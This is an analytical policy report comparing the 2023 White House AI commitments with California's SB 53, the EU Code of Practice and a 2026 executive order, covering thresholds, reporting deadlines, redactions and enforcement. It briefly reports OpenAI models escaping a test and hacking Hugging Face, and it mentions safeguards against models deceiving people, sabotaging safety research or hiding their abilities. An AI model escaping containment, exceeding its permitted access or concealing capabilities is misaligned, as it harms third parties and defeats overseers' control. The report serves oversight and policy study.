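A new rule with clearer wording might settle disagreements that more disclosure can't. Since 2023, California and the European Union have passed binding rules on several subjects covered by the White House commitments, and President Trump has ordered a voluntary scheme on one of them. These rules may also have ended the commitments.

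### Whether the commitments have ended

The commitments last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the White House's July text doesn't specify whose regulations count or whether one commitment can end before the others.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the easiest candidate to rule out. It directed several agencies to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and it states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The scheme is voluntary, like the accord of September 2026, so it doesn't meet the condition.

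California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is a stronger candidate. The table compares the commitments with the statute as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

| 2023 commitment | Nearest duty in SB 53 | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Assess catastrophic risks under a published framework | Bias and other societal risks |
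| Information sharing | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Sharing with other companies |
| Model-weight security | Publish and follow security practices for unreleased weights | An explicit requirement for an insider-threat programme |
| Bounties | Publish a way for people to contact the developer | Any reward for reporting weaknesses |
| Marking AI-made content | None | The whole subject |
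| Public reporting | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Fairness, bias and limits in performance |
| Research on societal risks | None | The whole subject |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | None | The whole subject |

SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It therefore overlaps with only part of the 2023 text, so it has not ended the commitments if they all end together. If they can end one at a time, the sixth commitment, on public reporting, is the closest match, but it lists fairness and bias, which a company could leave out of its reports and still comply with SB 53.

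The statute also doesn't apply to every signatory. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Palantir, for example, probably has no duties under it. Because the statute doesn't apply to such companies, it presumably doesn't release them from their promises.

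The EU's AI Act is formally a regulation, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). But those duties apply to models on the European market. The July text's opening page mentions bipartisan legislation "at home", so the drafters most likely had American rules in mind. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still hoped that California's experience would inform federal policy.

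On the better reading, the commitments still apply to all sixteen companies, but a large developer could argue in good faith that SB 53 has replaced parts of the first, third and sixth.

Signatories' statements are consistent with this reading but don't establish it. Google didn't argue that the sixth commitment had lapsed when it answered its critics in April 2025, but SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Anthropic still had a page on its voluntary commitments in July 2026, but keeping the page doesn't amount to declaring that each promise still binds the company. A reviewer should ask every signatory which commitments it considers in force.

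### What Wang and colleagues recommended

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments have precise wording, public verification, and duties that fit each company, or at least its place in the AI supply chain. They wanted the text to identify which companies belong in which place.

They also wanted each company to explain in its progress report what it had changed because of its promises. This would help in judging cases like OpenAI's grant programme, which began before the promise.

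The researchers found that the White House had already adopted some of this advice in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Meta and Microsoft were given different duties, which is evidence that the White House followed the recommendation about roles. It is weaker evidence that the White House followed the other two, since a duty can suit a company's role and still be vague or impossible to check.

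### The later texts compared

The EU's detailed rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can choose to sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to models with "systemic risk". Meta refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

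| Question | July text, 2023 | SB 53 | EU Code | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above the "current industry frontier" | Over 10²⁶ training operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Which releases? | New and "significant" public ones | New or "substantially modified" models | New models, and changes that materially undermine the case for safety | No rule on modified versions |
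| When is a report due? | No date | At or before deployment | By market launch, to the regulator | No report; government access for up to 30 days before other partners |
| What can a company withhold? | Dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish | Material on listed grounds, with an explanation | Almost nothing from the regulator, more from the public | Access is subject to nondisclosure terms |
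| Who can check? | Nobody appointed | California's Attorney General can sue | The EU's AI Office | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers |

**Covered models.** SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how they rank against rivals. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would fail if OpenAI had used more than that to train it. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But companies don't always publish how much computing they used, so the public may not be able to tell whether a model is covered. The statute does require California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

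The AI Act comes closer to the 2023 wording. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which would bring back the argument about a moving frontier. In practice, the Act too relies largely on a numerical threshold. PPC Land reports that the extra duties for systemic risk apply above 10²⁵ operations, and that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or expecting to.

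The June 2026 order lets a developer ask the government whether a model qualifies before releasing it, an option that didn't exist in 2023. But outside reviewers can't apply the threshold themselves, because the director of the National Security Agency sets it through classified tests. Those tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, so labels such as "preview" and "experimental" matter much less. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would probably cover a closed trial with a few testers, but it would be hard to apply to Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers.

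The phrase "substantially modified" is still open to dispute because each large developer chooses its own test for when a change is big enough to need a new report. The developer has to describe that test in its framework, so readers can compare it with what the company does.

Under the EU rules, it matters less whether a developer's later version of a model is "new". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says further training by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code still requires companies to update their reports on existing models when capabilities change materially and, for their most capable models, at least every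 six months, with some exceptions.

**Due dates.** The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be easiest to settle under SB 53, which requires the report no later than deployment. The Code also requires the report by launch, but allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must meanwhile send an interim report justifying its decision to proceed. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, so it would have missed even the extended deadline by one business day.

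That comparison makes the Code look stricter than it is, however, because its deadline is for a report to the regulator. Its requirement to inform the public is hardly firmer than "as appropriate". Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code sets no date for it.

**Redactions.** The 2023 text did not make clear whether a company could omit a dangerous-capability test without saying so. SB 53 requires a company that redacts part of a report to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years. This requirement is close to how critics read the 2023 exception. But SB 53 also allows redactions for trade secrets, which the 2023 exception did not mention.

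Under the Code, the AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public summary can omit sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken safeguards, and the Code doesn't require the company to mark where it omitted material.

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. Companies must send summaries of some risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer state laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin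 Newsom asked for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

The EU's AI Office has wider powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Definitions for the old adjectives

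The Code also has a glossary, which the 2023 text lacked. The glossary (Samwald et al.) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. People can still dispute what is suitable, but a company can no longer claim to be the only judge of what is appropriate. The glossary also says that an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The 2023 text mentioned "independent domain experts" without defining "independent".

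The definition of "non-state external threats" is unusually concrete. It describes attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Security staff can test a system against such a team, but they could not design a comparable test from the phrase "appropriately secure environment" alone.

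Both sets of rules also address whether to read a clause literally or according to its purpose, a question that divided reviewers of the 2023 bounty clause. Signatories to the Code accept that its measures should be read in light of their aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A company that followed the words of a rule but defeated its aim would have a weaker defence under either text.

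### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. But according to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company treated the model as high-risk without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

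The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so such a failure would be a violation.

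OpenAI's answer depended on the wording of its own framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. By OpenAI's account, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

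Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the critics have read the framework correctly, autonomy is irrelevant and OpenAI broke the law if the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on the model's autonomy, which nobody can yet measure well. More test results would help only with assessing autonomy, not with deciding which reading is correct. The evidence Nolan reported therefore doesn't settle the allegation, for much the same reason that the allegation about GPT-4.1 remains unsettled.

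OpenAI deserves less benefit of the doubt here than it did in 2025, because it wrote the disputed rule alone and could have changed it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. If the words "in conjunction with" narrowed the rule, a sentence in a system card probably did not meet that requirement, but OpenAI had nothing to amend if the words only restated what the framework already meant.

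SB 53 lets the Attorney General take OpenAI to court, where a judge could decide what the framework requires. The 2023 commitments provided no way to settle such a question. Nobody else can sue under SB 53, so the question stays open unless the Attorney General acts. In February 2026 the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### An incident the definition missed

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was over details that SB 53 left to the company. Later in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The hack showed that a definition in the law was clear but too narrow. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

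Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a mistake. Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm.

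The Code would probably have covered it, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Its incident-reporting provisions count the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, while its whistleblower provisions also count theft that leads to property damage.

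### Whether precise rules make things worse

Critics of precise rules argue that companies will do only what the text requires, and that the text will soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, favours mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues likewise warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but add that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

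The hack supports the part of the objection that says definitions become outdated. California's yearly review is only a partial remedy, because the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions but the Legislature must adopt them. Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January.

A clear minimum at least lets outsiders see whether a company reached it. The risk that companies will do no more is a less convincing objection to replacing the 2023 text, since they could already do the minimum under its vague wording, and outsiders often couldn't tell. But SB 53 gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise in its framework. The law's drafters should worry about that incentive. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than a safety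 plan of the company's choice and honesty about following it.

The Code limits that freedom by requiring each framework to be "state-of-the-art". This standard can rise as methods improve, but it is vague enough to dispute. It is still more workable than the 2023 terms because the AI Office receives the full framework and can question the company about it.

The argument for precise rules is strongest for dates, publication and the right to check. For example, a rule requiring a report on release day doesn't become obsolete when models improve, and the company can still choose which tests to run.
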